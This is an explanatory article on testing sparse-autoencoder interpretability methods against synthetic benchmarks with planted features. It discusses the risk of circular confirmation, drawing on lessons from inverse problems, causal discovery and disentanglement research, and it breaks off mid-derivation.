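# Testing theories of interpretability on benchmarks with known features, and the risk of circular confirmation

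## Features, sparse autoencoders and benchmarks with known answers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what information trained neural networks hold at each stage of a computation and how later stages use it. Much of the field relies on tools meant to separate features, the individual pieces of information mixed together in a network's internal numbers. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check the tools against one. Instead, they prove theorems about idealised networks and test the tools on artificial data whose features they chose themselves.

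Testing a theory of interpretability on benchmarks with known features can be circular. If the theorem, the tool and the synthetic data all rest on the same assumptions about how networks store information, a good score may show only that those assumptions are consistent with each other. Sparse autoencoders have the most developed theory of any interpretability tool, and the most benchmarks of this kind.

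### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input (in a language model, each word or fragment of a word), a layer produces a list of numbers, a vector called the activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in the activation, such as the text being in French or the sentence mentioning a dog. Each number in the list corresponds to a neuron. Some neurons represent a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models single-feature neurons seem to be rare.

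The usual way round this is to look for features in directions and not in single neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$a \approx \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c_i$ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the hypothesis into two claims, that features combine by addition and that the length of a feature's vector represents its intensity. They also distinguish a weak version (some features work this way) from a strong one (all do), and cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated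 geometry than a single direction. The weak version has decent support, but most of the benchmarks discussed here assume the strong one.

A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions. A network can store more features than that if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network could store far more features than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, where one active feature makes others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, interference does little harm because overlapping features are seldom active together.

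*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the activation is $c_1 - c_2$. A positive activation means that only the first feature is on, and a negative one means that only the second is. Applying a ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged) to the activation recovers the first feature, and applying it to the negative of the activation recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the activation is zero, just as when neither is on. If each feature is on independently for one input in a hundred, the ReLU readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout captures half, however rare the features are. Recovering features from superposition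 therefore takes a nonlinear step as well as sparsity.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a bigger one. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The units that hold these results are the latents, and only a few are active on any one input. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent its own direction, scales that direction by the latent's value and adds everything up. The sum is an approximate copy $\hat a$ of the original activation:

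$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $w_j$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of latent $j$, and the hope is that it coincides with one of the feature directions $d_i$. The word "latent" keeps the SAE's units apart from the network's features, since whether the two coincide is exactly what is in dispute. An SAE normally has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so that it has somewhere to put features in superposition. In the original design, training lowers this loss:

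$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The true features do not appear in this loss, so an SAE scores well by reconstructing activations accurately with little latent activity, and any recovery of the features is a by-product.

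The original SAE uses a plain ReLU for $\sigma$, and its penalty shrinks every active latent's output. A reader's comment under Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early report on these networks, gives a small example. If one latent should output 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the size of the output, the loss is lowest at 1.5. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which it outputs zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so $k$ is only an average per input and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

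Matryoshka SAEs usually select latents as BatchTopK does, but they are also trained so that each of several nested groups of latents, from the smallest up to the full set, can reconstruct the activation on its own. The nesting is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent ("animal") fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one ("dog") activates instead.

### Why researchers make their own answer key

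No one specifies a language model's features in advance. They result from training, and researchers have to find them. Researchers also don't fully agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit this definition is slightly circular. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

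Researchers can't directly measure how well an SAE recovers a real model's features, so they use proxy metrics. One is how accurately the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. Another is how well a written description of a latent predicts when it will fire. The documentation for *SynthSAEBench*, a large synthetic benchmark from Decode Research, describes these proxies as so noisy that it is hard to tell whether a new SAE design is better or merely different. Decode Research has an interest in criticizing the proxies because it offers an alternative, but even a proxy with no noise could measure the wrong thing.

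Artificial data with known features is fairly simple to make, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the ground-truth features. For each artificial input, they then chose which features fired. In the simpler of their two settings, each feature fired independently with probability 0.00625, so about 20 were active at a time. They gave each active feature a random positive strength, multiplied its direction by that strength, and added the results to get one activation. They trained the SAE only on these activations, then scored it against the true directions and the record of which features fired.

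The generator is the procedure that turns ground-truth features into activations, and whoever builds the benchmark chooses all of its properties. SynthSAEBench includes correlated features and features nested inside one another, while the Linear Representation Bench satisfies the assumptions of one particular theory by design. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the linear representation hypothesis is true because the generator only adds vectors.

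### Measuring recovery

Two common scores need no answer key. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's copy captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \mathbb{E}[a]\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. L0 is the average number of latents active at once, $\mathbb{E}\,[\#\{j : z_j \neq 0\}]$. On artificial data, a researcher can compare L0 with the true average number of active features.

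Feature recovery itself does need the key. The simplest measure takes each ground-truth feature and finds the latent whose direction lies closest to it, by cosine similarity:

$$r_i = \max_j \frac{\langle d_i, w_j\rangle}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered when $r_i$ exceeds 0.8, which allows the two directions to differ by up to about 37 degrees. This threshold is a fairly lenient convention. The rule also lets one latent be the best match for several features.

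The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, closes that loophole. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took it from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals. It pairs features with latents one to one, choosing the pairing $M$ that gives the highest total similarity, and averages over the $n$ pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle d_i, w_j\rangle|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

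The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. The number $n$ is the smaller of the feature and latent counts, so an SAE with 100 perfect latents scores 1 even if the generator has 1,000 features and the SAE misses the other 900.

The choice between the two matching rules doesn't always change much. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared them on pairs of SAEs trained on a real model and found very similar trends. The looser rule gave slightly higher values because it lets a latent match one that is already matched. But recovery figures from different benchmarks rarely come from the same combination of generator, threshold and matching rule, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating them as a common rate.

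A latent can point the right way and still fire at the wrong times. To catch this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, treat each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present. Recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

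$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

### A perfect copy with the wrong features

Suppose a network represents three features (red, round and shiny) along three perpendicular directions. Every object in the data has exactly two of these features, each at strength 1, and the three possible pairs are equally common. The activations are therefore (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1).

An SAE with three latents could learn red, round and shiny, or it could learn the pairs red-and-round, red-and-shiny and round-and-shiny. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the pairs. For example, the red-and-round latent computes $\sqrt2\,(\text{red}+\text{round}-1)$, which equals $\sqrt2$ on red, round objects and zero on the others. Multiplying this by the unit direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs the activation exactly.

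| Measure | Latents for single features | Latents for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty per input (before multiplying by λ) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Features with a match above 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mean F1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly. The one with the wrong latents is sparser and has the lower training loss, so better training would favor them. Shi and colleagues give the general reason, which is that representing a conjunction with one latent uses fewer active latents than representing its parts with two. The SAE with the wrong latents found none of the features but still has an MCC of 0.71, so a single score can be misleading.

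The wrong answer is possible here only because every strength equals 1. If the data also included an object that is very red and slightly round, with activation (1, 0.5, 0), the three pair latents could not rebuild it exactly, because one of them would need a negative value, which a ReLU latent can't take. Whether the generator varies strengths, a seemingly minor choice, can therefore determine whether a method passes.

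The same gap appears at a larger scale. On the 3,200-feature data with equal firing rates, Korznikov and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE with the right number of latents and the right L0 explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 features had a match above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the features were recoverable. They attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which makes training less likely to settle on another decomposition.

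### The loop between theory and benchmark

Research of this kind goes round a loop with four steps:

1. State assumptions about how networks represent features, for instance that they add linearly and fire rarely.
2. Prove a theorem or design a method under those assumptions.
3. Build a benchmark with known features and run the method on it.
4. Revise the theory or the method in the light of the result, and start again.

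Song and colleagues cover the first three steps. They assume that each activation combines at most $k$ features, and adapt a theorem on identifiability, the condition under which the data allow only one set of features, up to order and scale. They then test it on 16 random features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE with $k$ set to three and exactly 16 latents reached an MCC of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard SAE. These scores probably understate the difference, because random directions overlap a good deal in so few dimensions, and by a rough calculation a dictionary of random vectors would score about 0.6. However, the TopK SAE was given the number of features and the number active at a time, which nobody knows for a language model.

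*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a theory implying that an SAE fully recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Experiments on synthetic data modelled on the set-up of Elhage and colleagues gave the same result. The paper then proposes a reweighted SAE, which came closer than an ordinary SAE to the true features on synthetic data where they were less sparse. Synthetic data cannot show whether a language model's features are sparse enough for an ordinary SAE to recover them fully.

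The circularity began in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether networks use superposition. They had no ground truth for features, so they made synthetic ones. They assumed that features are sparse, outnumber neurons and vary in importance, and they trained very small networks to compress such features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

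Later that year Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the company Conjecture, took up the reverse problem of recovering the planted features from the compressed activations alone. They generated data with twice as many features as dimensions, made some features more common than others, and trained a plain ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. To their slight surprise, it worked. Recovery was good across an almost tenfold range of penalties, and stayed nearly complete when the autoencoder had up to eight times as many latents as there were features. When the penalty was too weak, though, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well but learned the wrong features.

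They then tried the method on a small six-layer language model. Its true features weren't known, so they relied on indirect signs, such as how many latents never fired and how closely SAEs of different sizes agreed with each other. These signs didn't match those from the artificial data. They planned to revise the benchmark itself by changing the artificial data until the signs matched, perhaps by adding noise, letting each feature's direction vary or packing in more features. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the language-model autoencoders had just needed more training. If so, the mismatch wasn't evidence against the artificial data.

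## What a benchmark can confirm when it shares the theory's assumptions

A mismatch like the Conjecture team's has more than one possible cause, and successes are ambiguous too. A good score on a benchmark can seem to support four different claims:

1. The theorem follows from its assumptions.
2. Its approximations hold at realistic sizes.
3. Training reaches the solution that the theorem describes.
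4. Real networks satisfy the assumptions.

A matched benchmark is one whose generator satisfies the assumptions of the theory under test. It can provide evidence about sizes and training, but not about whether real networks satisfy those assumptions.

### Four claims behind one score

Whether a theorem follows from its assumptions is a matter of logic, which mathematicians or proof-checking software can settle. An experiment could turn up a counterexample, but a hundred runs without one wouldn't prove the theorem.

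Sizes matter because theorems often rely on approximations. For example, a proof might depend on feature directions being almost perpendicular, which is reasonable only in large spaces. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.35 in the 8 dimensions that Song and colleagues used, 0.1 in Korznikov and colleagues' 100 dimensions, and 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, a plausible size for a language model's activations. Researchers can run one benchmark at several sizes and see whether the results approach the theorem's prediction.

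Matched benchmarks are most useful for studying training. Even if a theorem establishes that the true features give the lowest possible loss, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains an SAE, may not find them. A researcher who knows the true features can check whether the problem is the training procedure or the objective by building an SAE by hand with those features as its latents and comparing its loss with the trained SAE's. If the hand-built SAE has the lower loss, training failed to reach the lowest loss. If the trained SAE has the lower loss, the objective favors the wrong features, and more training won't help. The objective was the problem in the example of the red, round and shiny objects, because the latents for pairs had the lower loss.

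Song and colleagues' TopK SAE scored 0.97 on their artificial data, which a generator produces by adding up directions. The SAE would get the same score even if real language models stored most features as curves rather than directions, so the score can't be evidence about how those models store features.

Engineers sometimes design experiments that test these claims separately. *When is the combined load identifiable from a stress-intensity profile?* (2026) is about working out the loads on a cracked part from the stresses along the crack. Its theorem implies that exact data is enough to recover the loads exactly. When the procedure used the exact relationship between loads and stresses, the error was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero apart from rounding. When it used a relationship learned by a neural network, the error was about 0.48. So the theorem held in practice, and the error came from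 the learned relationship. Both tests used simulated stresses, though, so neither could show that real cracks behave like simulated ones.

### Why a failure can teach more than a pass

Suppose that half of all new SAE designs work on real models. A design that works passes a certain matched benchmark 95% of the time. One that doesn't work passes 80% of the time, because the benchmark is easy. (These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates.) Out of 200 designs, 95 of the 100 good ones pass and so do 80 of the 100 bad ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a design works, given its result:

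$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{95}{95+80}\approx 54\%, \qquad P(\text{works}\mid\text{fail}) = \frac{5}{5+20} = 20\%$$

A pass raises the probability from 50% to 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. The small gain from a pass comes from ruling out some designs that can't find features even under ideal conditions, not from learning anything about real networks.

A pass is seven times as likely as a failure, so it moves the probability only a seventh as far as a failure would. Anyone about to run the benchmark should therefore expect to learn rather little from it. Running more benchmarks of the same kind may not help much either. Five passes on independent tests with these rates would raise the probability to 70%, but matched benchmarks that share a generator's assumptions are far from independent.

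A pass is even weaker evidence when researchers tune the design to the benchmark. If they adjust a bad design until it passes as often as a good one, a pass leaves the probability at 50%. Giving the method information from the answer key, such as the true number of features, can have a similar effect.

The inference from failure also depends on the benchmark. Some more illustrative numbers, again starting from 50%:

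| Benchmark | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched and easy | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Impossible to solve | 0% | 0% | (no passes) | 50% |
| Harder than real models | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| Difficult in the way real models are | 85% | 30% | 74% | 18% |

When the data don't determine the answer, every method fails, so failure isn't evidence against any particular method. This can happen by accident. In the example of the red, round and shiny objects, nothing in the activations favored single features over pairs, so choosing pairs shouldn't count against an SAE. Researchers can rule out this problem by finding any method that succeeds. TopK succeeded on Korznikov and colleagues' data, which makes BatchTopK's failure there more informative.

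A benchmark can be solvable and still be harder than reality. An artificial dataset might contain more features than a real network does, or lack some regularity that helps SAEs on real activations. Good designs would then fail often, and a pass would be more informative than a failure. Calling a benchmark a lower bound, meaning a test that every good method ought to pass, assumes that the benchmark is no harder than real models.

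### The inverse crime

Researchers in other fields faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Solving an inverse problem means working backwards from measurements to what produced them, such as finding an object's shape from the sound waves it scatters. To test a method, researchers often choose an object, calculate the measurements it would produce, and check whether the method recovers the object. An SAE benchmark has the same structure, with features in place of the object and activations in place of the measurements.

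The mathematicians Colton and Kress named this problem the "inverse crime" in their textbook *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory* (1992). A researcher commits it by using the same model to generate artificial measurements and to work backwards from them. Colton and Kress warned that this can make the inversion trivial, and called it crucial to generate the data with a solver that has "no connection to the inverse solver".

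Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, concludes that such tests aren't always trivial. He considers the simplest case, with one unknown number and one measurement. If an unknown $x$ between 0 and 1 produces the measurement $x - x^2$, a true value of 0.3 gives a measurement of 0.21. A researcher who uses the same formula to work backwards finds two answers, 0.3 and 0.7, and can't tell from the measurement which is correct, even though the model is perfect.

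Wirgin's example is a flat mirror that reflects a wave. The reflected wave repeats each time the mirror moves by half a wavelength, so one measurement fits infinitely many positions. Committing the inverse crime was useful here because it exposed the false positions and suggested a remedy, measuring again at another frequency and keeping the position that fits both measurements.

He also argues that an unconnected solver introduces its own error. In the example with $x - x^2$, a researcher who inverts the data with the simpler formula $x$ gets a single answer, 0.21, which is 30% too low. This mismatched test also gives no sign of the second solution, which the matched test revealed.

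Wirgin is right that matched tests are worth running, but all his examples are tests that uncover a problem. They don't make a success any more convincing, which was Colton and Kress's concern. He also admits that three examples, each with a single unknown, don't establish a general rule. His point applies well to SAEs, where a matched benchmark can reveal that several sets of features explain the same activations, though it can't show that a language model's activations come from the benchmark's formula.

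Some researchers deliberately use the same model to generate test data and to interpret it. *Physics-informed waveform inversion using pretrained wavefield neural operators* (2025) describes a method that maps underground rock using a neural network trained to predict seismic waves. One of its tests uses that same network to produce the "observed" data. This removes any mismatch between the data and the wave model, so researchers can see how well the rest of the method works.

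*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) also applies the term to training data, in the form of pairs of images and measurements that researchers simulate from a known model. It warns that such pairs usually don't reflect reality well.

Avoiding the inverse crime, where the same model generates the data and inverts it, isn't enough to make a test realistic. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) compared two ways of reconstructing a CT scan from a small number of X-ray angles: total variation, a classical method that favors images made of flat patches, and a method that relies on a small neural network trained to remove noise from images. Abo Oraig committed the crime in the first experiments by using one matrix for both steps. In later ones, he simulated the measurements on a grid five times finer. With 20 angles, the finer grid changed the measurements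 by only about 6% of the size of the noise.

The choice of test images made a large difference. At moderate noise, a network trained on handwritten digits beat total variation by about 3.4 decibels on other digits but lost by 3.1 decibels on pictures of clothing. (Higher decibels mean a more accurate image.) A network trained on clothing beat total variation by 2.2 decibels on the same clothing pictures. On real CT slices, a network trained on such slices ranged from 0.93 decibels worse than total variation to 0.33 better, depending on the dose and the number of angles. These results concern one small network, but they suggest that using a different solver removes only one of the assumptions that a method and its test can share.

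### Clues that nobody planted

The inverse crime is easy to spot, because the researcher knows they used the same model to generate the data and to invert it. Shared assumptions can also enter a benchmark unnoticed, as happened in causal discovery.

Causal discovery methods try to infer from observations which variables cause which. To test them, researchers commonly generate a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, simulate data from it, and check how much of the graph a method recovers. The graphs are usually directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which following the arrows never leads back to the start. Two methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM, had done remarkably well on these tests.

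Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a simple reason. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some random noise. If $A$ causes $B$ with weight $w$, then

$$B = wA + N_B, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(B) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$$

An effect's variance combines the variance passed on by its causes with its own noise. In a chain of three variables with weights of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1, the variances are 1, 3.25 and about 8.3. Sorting the variables by increasing variance therefore gives their causal order.

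Reisach and colleagues measured this clue with a score they named varsortability, the share of directed paths through the graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A score of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers their order completely, and 0.5 is chance level. They simulated random graphs of two types with 10, 30 or 50 variables, drew 1,000 samples from each, and repeated every setting ten times. The weights had absolute values between 0.5 and 2, following common practice. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in every setting.

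They then wrote a deliberately crude method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables each one depends on. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM on the raw data. When they standardized the data, rescaling every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse. A second version of GOLEM, which allows unequal noise, improved but still didn't recover the true graphs.

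Variance is a legitimate clue to the causal graph in some settings. If all the noise terms have equal variance, for example, the data provably determine the graph. But this guarantee requires the true scale of each variable, and real variables come in arbitrary units. Switching a distance from meters to yards changes its variance without changing what causes it. On a real dataset of protein signals, Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM dominated on that dataset.

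Standardizing didn't remove every clue to causal direction. Reisach and colleagues also simulated chains of variables and asked which end was the start, which correlations alone shouldn't normally reveal. In chains of three, sorting by variance gave the right direction 97.5% of the time on raw data and 50% on standardized data. But neighboring variables tend to be more strongly correlated further down the chain, because more of each variable's variance comes from its cause. A rule based on this pattern was right 73% of the time on standardized chains of three and 97% of the time on chains of ten. Its accuracy on chains of ten fell to 56% when the weights were between 0.1 and 0.9 in size, so the clue came largely from how the researchers had chosen the weights.

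The good scores of NOTEARS and GOLEM were better evidence that their training could exploit differences in variance than that it could find causal structure. Generators of artificial activations also have regularities, such as independent random directions or equal firing rates, and these could help an SAE in ways that a language model's activations wouldn't.

### No recovery without assumptions

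Research on disentanglement shows why looking for a method with no built-in assumptions can't work. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each underlying factor in the data, so changing only the color of an object in a picture, for example, changes only one number. Researchers hoped that neural networks could learn such representations from unlabeled pictures.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. Suppose that two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, both follow a standard bell curve. Define two new numbers by mixing them:

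$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. True factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ can therefore produce exactly the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as true factors $z_1$ and $z_2$. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two cases. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a continuous distribution, and there are always infinitely many thoroughly mixed alternatives. To recover the right factors, a method needs built-in preferences that match structure in the data.

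Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing preferences worked. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets with known factors, with six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start, which often made enough difference for a model with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting.

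The known factors were also needed to find the good runs. Scores that don't use them, such as reconstruction error, were of little help. Locatello and colleagues chose settings by their results on one dataset and then used them in new runs. With the same dataset and disentanglement score but a new random start, these settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time. When the dataset and the score were both picked afresh, this fell to 54.9%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that even the scores that use the known factors don't always agree on which representations are disentangled.

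SAEs can get around the theorem because they are built on the assumption that features are sparse and combine by addition. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are zero most of the time, their mixtures are zero less often, so a preference for sparsity favors the original pair. This is the kind of built-in preference that the theorem requires, and it helps only if the true features are sparse. On a generator that makes them sparse, success shows that the SAE can use the assumption. Each SAE design also enforces sparsity in its own way, such as by fixing the number of active latents, and this may suit one generator better than another.

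### Safeguards from other fields

The most direct response to the inverse crime is to generate the test data another way. Abo Oraig's finer grid is one example, though he notes that it only reduces the crime. Hanold, Boffi and colleagues (2026), in *AdjointFlow*, changed the solver. Their neural network reconstructs an object from scattered waves by refining a quick estimate based on physics. They trained it on measurements from an eighth-order solver, then tested it on measurements from sixth-order and fourth-order solvers, which approximate the wave equation less closely.

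| Test images | Error, 8th-order solver | Error, 6th-order solver | Error, 4th-order solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepp–Logan (a simplified head scan) | 0.379% | 0.382% | 0.726% |
| Small triangles | 1.108% | 1.122% | 1.112% |
| Overlapping squares | 1.143% | 1.150% | 1.242% |

Only the Shepp–Logan error rose much, and it stayed under 1%. Hanold and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to such changes. But the test was fairly gentle. Although the simulated measurements differed by up to 10%, the quick estimates that the network starts from barely changed, and all three solvers approximate the same equation. Adding 10% random noise to the measurements did more damage, raising the Shepp–Logan error to 2.8% and the error on a set of brain scans from 3.4% to 21.6%. It therefore matters which assumption a test breaks, because a method that tolerates one kind of mismatch may not tolerate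 another.

Baselines guard against clues that nobody knows about. Reisach and colleagues recommend that causal discovery benchmarks report varsortability and include a method like sortnregress. If such a crude method does as well as a sophisticated algorithm, the benchmark isn't testing what it was meant to. They also ask researchers to state whether they standardized their data. They were partly inspired by a competition on climate data, in which ordinary regression had beaten causal discovery algorithms because the sizes of its coefficients revealed the causal links.

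Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't use the true factors to tune settings, because a user with unlabeled data couldn't do the same. It also isn't enough to show that some setting and some random start give a good result, because this proves that a good model exists without helping anyone find it. They ask researchers to state their built-in assumptions and any hidden supervision, test on varied datasets, and demonstrate a practical benefit. The CT study shows why a practical test is useful. On digits, Abo Oraig's network produced more accurate images than total variation but was worse at revealing small artificial lesions.

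The strongest safeguard is to test the method on a case where the truth is known independently of the simulation. Astronomers infer the shapes of asteroids from light curves, which record how an asteroid's brightness changes as it spins. Kaasalainen and Ďurech (2020), in *Asteroid models from generalised projections*, describe two such checks. One used a model asteroid of known shape in a laboratory. The researchers recovered its shape well even though their assumptions about how its surface scattered light were certainly wrong, so the method can work when at least that assumption is false. The other check used data from spacecraft that had visited real asteroids, including Eros, Gaspra and Itokawa.

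Interpretability researchers can build small networks with known computations, much like the laboratory asteroid, but they have no equivalent of a spacecraft visit for language models. The visits also showed that choosing the model with the best fit can mean rejecting a more accurate one. The spacecraft's accurate shapes produced light curves that matched the telescope data less well than those from the simplified shapes astronomers had inferred. Kaasalainen and Ďurech attributed this to systematic errors in the data and an imperfect model of how the surfaces scatter light.

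## A theory of dictionary learning and the benchmark built to satisfy it

As with the asteroid shapes, the SAE that fits its data best may not be the most accurate one. Tang and colleagues (2025) offered a theory of this failure, a benchmark that follows the linear representation hypothesis exactly, and a technique for improving recovery in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning*, later revised as *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Because one team supplied the assumptions, theorems, benchmark and remedy, their work is a good case for checking how well the parts fit together.

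### When the data determine the features

Dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of directions (the dictionary) from data points that each combine a few of them. Researchers in signal processing studied it long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. For example, if two features in a plane are rarely on together, most data points lie along two lines, and a plot of the points shows the directions.

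In 2010 Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass studied methods that look for the dictionary with the smallest total feature strengths. They proved that for random sparse data the true dictionary is usually a local optimum, meaning that no small change to its directions lowers the total. The proof assumes that there are as many features as dimensions and that the features' directions are close enough to perpendicular. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of dimensions. The proof doesn't rule out a very different, wrong dictionary with an even lower total.

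In 2012, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright dropped the condition on angles and gave an algorithm that provably finds the whole dictionary in a reasonable time, as long as no more than roughly $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ features are on at once. They still needed the number of features to equal the number of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover superposition, the case SAEs are designed for.

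More recent work on SAEs does cover it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) first examines whether features are identifiable when they outnumber the dimensions, since no training method can be guaranteed to recover features that aren't. It then proves that a method called Bias Adaptation recovers all of them under the paper's statistical model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* studies the SAE's loss instead. It assumes that features fire independently and with identical distributions, and it counts recovery as full only if the latents of the SAE with the lowest loss match the true features, in any order and ignoring unused latents.

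Each of these theorems depends on how the data arise. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique of SAEs on a Stanford University website, says the conditions for full identifiability are unlikely to occur in practice. It also points out that even an SAE with no reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity needn't have a unique set of latents.

### One feature at a time

Tang and colleagues start from the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, with directions of length 1 and nonnegative strengths. Each of the $n$ features fires independently with a small probability $p$. The overlap between any two directions, measured by their inner product, is at most $M$.

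The theory covers SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one component of a network from its input, and a crosscoder reconstructs activations from several layers together. All three have an encoder and a decoder, with a function $\sigma$ between them that either keeps each value or sets it to zero. The loss in the theory is just the reconstruction error, with no L1 penalty, so any pressure towards sparsity has to come from $\sigma$.

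If $p$ is tiny, two features almost never fire together. The loss is then close to a sum of separate errors, one for each feature on its own:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\big\lVert d_i - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,d_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The weight $m_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ fires alone, multiplied by the average square of its strength when it is on. To derive this, Tang and colleagues sort inputs by the number of active features. Inputs with none contribute nothing, inputs with one give the sum above, and inputs with two or more go into an error term. Factoring the strength out of the error works for ReLU and TopK, whose outputs double when the input doubles. It may fail for JumpReLU, because a weak feature can fall below the threshold.

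The approximation turns a problem about thousands of interacting features into $n$ small ones. It also makes an SAE unnecessary. If at most one feature is ever on, each nonzero activation points along a feature direction, so rescaling these activations to length 1 and deleting duplicates gives the full dictionary. The data therefore determine the features, and when Tang and colleagues describe SAEs as non-identifiable in this setting, the ambiguity is in the reconstruction loss.

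### Zero loss without the features

The approximate loss is zero exactly when every feature, presented alone, comes out of the SAE unchanged:

$$d_i = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,d_i) \quad \text{for all } i$$

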